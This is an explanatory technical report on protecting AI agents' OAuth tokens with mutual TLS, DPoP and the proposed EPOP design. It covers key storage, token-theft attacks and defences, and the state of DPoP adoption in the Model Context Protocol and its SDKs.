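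If a load balancer terminates the TLS connection in front of tools.example, it has to pass the client's certificate details to the application. Campbell and colleagues leave the method to the operator. The application must accept these details only from its own load balancer, because a certificate is not secret and an attacker may have a copy.

Mutual TLS blocks companies that decrypt employees' web traffic to inspect it, just as it blocks an attacker, so these companies would have to exempt tools.example from inspection. DPoP works through an inspection proxy if the proxy leaves the request URL unchanged.

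Replacing a certificate invalidates the access tokens bound to it. The client can normally use its refresh token to get a new access token. But if login.example has also bound a desktop assistant's refresh token to the old certificate, the user may have to sign in again. An overnight job would stop if its certificate expired while nobody was there to sign in again.

Mutual TLS is also awkward for browser applications because the browser may open a window asking the user which certificate to use. Fett and colleagues give this poor user experience as one reason for developing DPoP.

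### Malicious code and stored keys

If the assistant keeps its private key in an ordinary file, malicious code running under the developer's account can copy the key along with the tokens, and the attacker can then sign valid requests on another computer. Storing a DPoP key beside Claude Code's token file on Linux would therefore add little protection.

A key held in a security chip, or in another store that does not release it, can't be copied this way. Someone who steals a backup of the user's files would get tokens without the key. However, malicious code still running may be able to use the chip to sign new proofs. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker can then send those proofs and the tokens to another device and use them there while the client is online. An agent that works through the night gives the attacker more time to do this than an application the user closes after a few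 minutes.

An attacker can also use the client's key to sign proofs with future timestamps and save them for later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer, copies them to another machine, and uses them there to bypass the bank's audit controls.

The access-token hash limits this attack. A tool-call proof made at 10:20 works only with an access token that already existed then, so it becomes useless when that token expires, at most an hour later in the running example. The attacker could also prepare a proof for the token endpoint and use it with a stolen refresh token to get a new access token, but they could not have prepared a tool-call proof for that token without knowing its value.

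A server nonce prevents the use of prepared proofs more directly. The attacker can't predict the nonce that tools.example will require tomorrow, so they would need access to the key again. Fett and colleagues advise against long-lived access tokens when servers do not use nonces.

Even with a nonce and a security chip, malicious code could start a new sign-in with a key the attacker controls. In a browser application, it may be able to do this without user action if the user's session with the authorization server is still active.

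### Adoption in MCP

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol rules require clients to send access tokens as bearer tokens. Neither DPoP nor mutual TLS appears in the rules' list of supported standards or in the accompanying advice on token theft.

In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers announced a roadmap that includes finalizing DPoP and encouraging its adoption, under the heading of agent identity and enterprise security. The 16 November version assigns this work to an Agent Identity group that was still forming, and does not mention mutual TLS.

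The same version moves the next specification release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. Proposals must be final and merged by mid-January. In late November, the Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals had no entry for DPoP, and the draft *Security Considerations* for the next release still had the July advice on token theft. DPoP therefore looks unlikely to become part of the core specification in March.

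DPoP could arrive separately as an extension, since authorization extensions can have their own release schedule. On 1 August, the Model Context Protocol had two authorization extensions, one for unattended clients and one for Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Clients would have to add support for a DPoP extension explicitly, because authorization extensions are never active by default.

Developers can already build DPoP into systems where they control every part. The blog post *Implement a secure MCP server using OAuth DPoP and Duende identity provider* (damienbod, 2025) shows how to connect a web application to a tool server that requires DPoP tokens, with Duende's IdentityServer as the authorization server for both. Curity's *DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession)* documents DPoP support in another authorization server and recommends it for public clients and for companies that find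 client certificates impractical to manage.

SDK support is less settled. Frontegg, an identity-management company, publishes an add-on that replaces the connection component in the official TypeScript SDK with one that signs DPoP proofs. The add-on's example connects to Frontegg's own gateway. A contributor has proposed optional DPoP support for clients and tool servers in the official Python SDK.

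DPoP is more widely adopted outside MCP. According to WorkOS, the social network Bluesky requires it, and FAPI 2.0, a security profile used in banking, accepts it as one of two ways to bind tokens.

Ambekar (2026), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession*, proposes a different design called EPOP, which would bind authorization codes, access tokens and refresh tokens to the client's key in a single signed envelope. EPOP would also work over connections that don't use HTTP and let a client replace its key without interrupting its work. Ambekar, who works at eBay, lists MCP among the protocols EPOP would cover. EPOP is an individual proposal to the IETF, and its May version expired on 20 November 2026.

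A public tool server that required DPoP today would lock out ordinary MCP clients, which send bearer tokens. A company that runs its own client, authorization server and tool server could require it now.

If a service cannot change its tool server yet, RFC 9449 allows the authorization server to issue an ordinary bearer access token while binding the desktop assistant's refresh token to a DPoP key. This partial step requires new code only in the client and the authorization server. An attacker in front of tools.example could still use each captured access token until it expired, but a thief who copied the refresh token without the key could not use it to get new access tokens.
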